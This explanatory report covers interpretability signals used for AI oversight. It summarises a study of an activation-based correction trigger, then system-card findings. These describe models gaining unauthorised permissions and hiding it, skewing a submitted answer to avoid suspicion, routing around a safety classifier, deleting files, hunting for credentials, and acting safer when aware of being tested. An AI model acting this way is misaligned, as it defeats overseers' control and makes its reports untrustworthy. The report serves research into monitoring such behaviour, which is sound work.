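A system that intervenes automatically must recognize when to act and then make a change that works. Xun (2026) tested both steps in *Located but Not Releasable*, fixing the success criteria and the wording of possible conclusions before collecting the data. The model had only 25.7 million parameters and was tested on artificial questions about cause and effect, not on deception. On some problems, it followed a misleading correlation even though its activations contained information about the true causal structure.

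Xun first found where this information could affect the answer. On 48 suitable problems, replacing activations at the tokens that presented the misleading evidence reproduced, on average, 89 percent of the change in behavior caused by removing that evidence. The replacement activations came from a matched version of each problem, which an overseer would not normally have.

Xun therefore trained a small classifier to trigger a correction that doesn't need the matched version. The calibration set contained 40 problems, only nine of them positive examples. The trigger gave no false alarms on the ordinary problems held back for calibration, but it failed on new ones:

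| New problems | Should the trigger fire? | How often it fired |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problems, similar to the training data | No | 6.9–7.3% of answers |
| Unfamiliar problems with misleading correlations | Yes | 0 of 2,400 answers |

The failure was easy to miss because performance on ordinary problems barely changed. Xun at first concluded that the correction had disturbed the model without helping, but then found from the records that it had never been applied to the problems that needed it. Xun recommends counting how often such a trigger fires on the cases it is intended for.

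To find out whether the correction would have worked, Xun removed the trigger and applied the correction every time. The test fitted the model's answers to

answer = a × true causal effect + b

A perfect model would have a = 1 and b = 0. The value of b measures a constant pull toward the misleading correlation. It fell from 0.382 to 0.311 at half strength and to 0.264 at full strength, but stayed far above the target of 0.08. At full strength, a also fell from 0.82 to 0.57, so the answers depended less on the true effect.

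The correction added one vector for each problem, so a more complex change might work better. The numbers apply only to this small model, but they show that finding an effective place to intervene doesn't guarantee a reliable trigger or a practical correction.

### Concealment in a developer's own models

Some developers now report internal signals in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes two cases in which earlier versions of the model covered up their actions. In one, the model used a configuration file to gain permissions it was not supposed to have, and designed the code to disable itself afterward. Features related to concealment and strategic manipulation were active as it did so.

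In the other case, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task. It submitted that answer but widened its stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Features related to avoiding suspicion were active at that point. Anthropic reports these results as observations, not causal tests. The model was also reasoning openly about how to look plausible, so the features might have been responding to its words.

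Another case is more informative because the text did not mention concealment. After a safety classifier blocked a dangerous setting, the model planned to have the user add it later. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote the plan. But another tool, which translates activations into ordinary language, described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate. The features may therefore indicate that the model is getting around a check, but not that it regards this as wrong.

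The card includes causal tests for destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Anthropic took real sessions in which an earlier version of the model had taken such an action, replayed them from just before that point, and added steering vectors. Vectors for calm and other positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration, paranoia or careful thinking had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive-emotion activity was also higher before destructive actions than before the model stopped to think.

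Another test shows why a strong signal can be hard to interpret. In one session, the model searched a running program's memory for credentials it had not been given. Suppressing a feature labeled as unsafe and risky code made the model work on the task by ordinary means. Strongly amplifying the same feature also reduced the searching, but by making the model refuse. For some other features, moderate amplification increased bad behavior, while stronger amplification led to refusal.

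Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the forbidden action and a negative judgment of it, so weak activity makes the action more likely and strong activity triggers refusal. The experiments do not identify the components that would produce this switch. If the explanation is right, an overseer could not assume that stronger activity always means greater risk.

### Test awareness

A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness in simulated conversations with Mythos Preview, after removing those that openly mentioned evaluation. It found test awareness in 7.6 percent of the model's turns, and the model usually did not mention it. Another 9.4 percent were ambiguous. Anthropic also ran evaluations while steering against the model's representations of test awareness, which tests whether they affect behavior.

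In a similar, earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, subtracting a test-awareness vector raised the measured rate of misaligned behavior from 0 to 8 percent, according to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong. This suggests the original score was too favorable. But subtracting a vector may disrupt more than test awareness, so the size of the change is hard to interpret without comparing it to the effect of subtracting other vectors of the same strength.

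Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, though test awareness has had only modest effects on behavior so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a related measure, reasoning about how the model will be graded, but takes it from the model's written reasoning, so it can't detect awareness that the model doesn't write down.

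In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. Changes in a feature's activity also had no clear relationship with its causal effects. An overseer could therefore find the same feature in a later version of the model and still be wrong about its effect. Refusal heads present a different problem because they move between model generations. A model might also learn to defeat an internal monitor.
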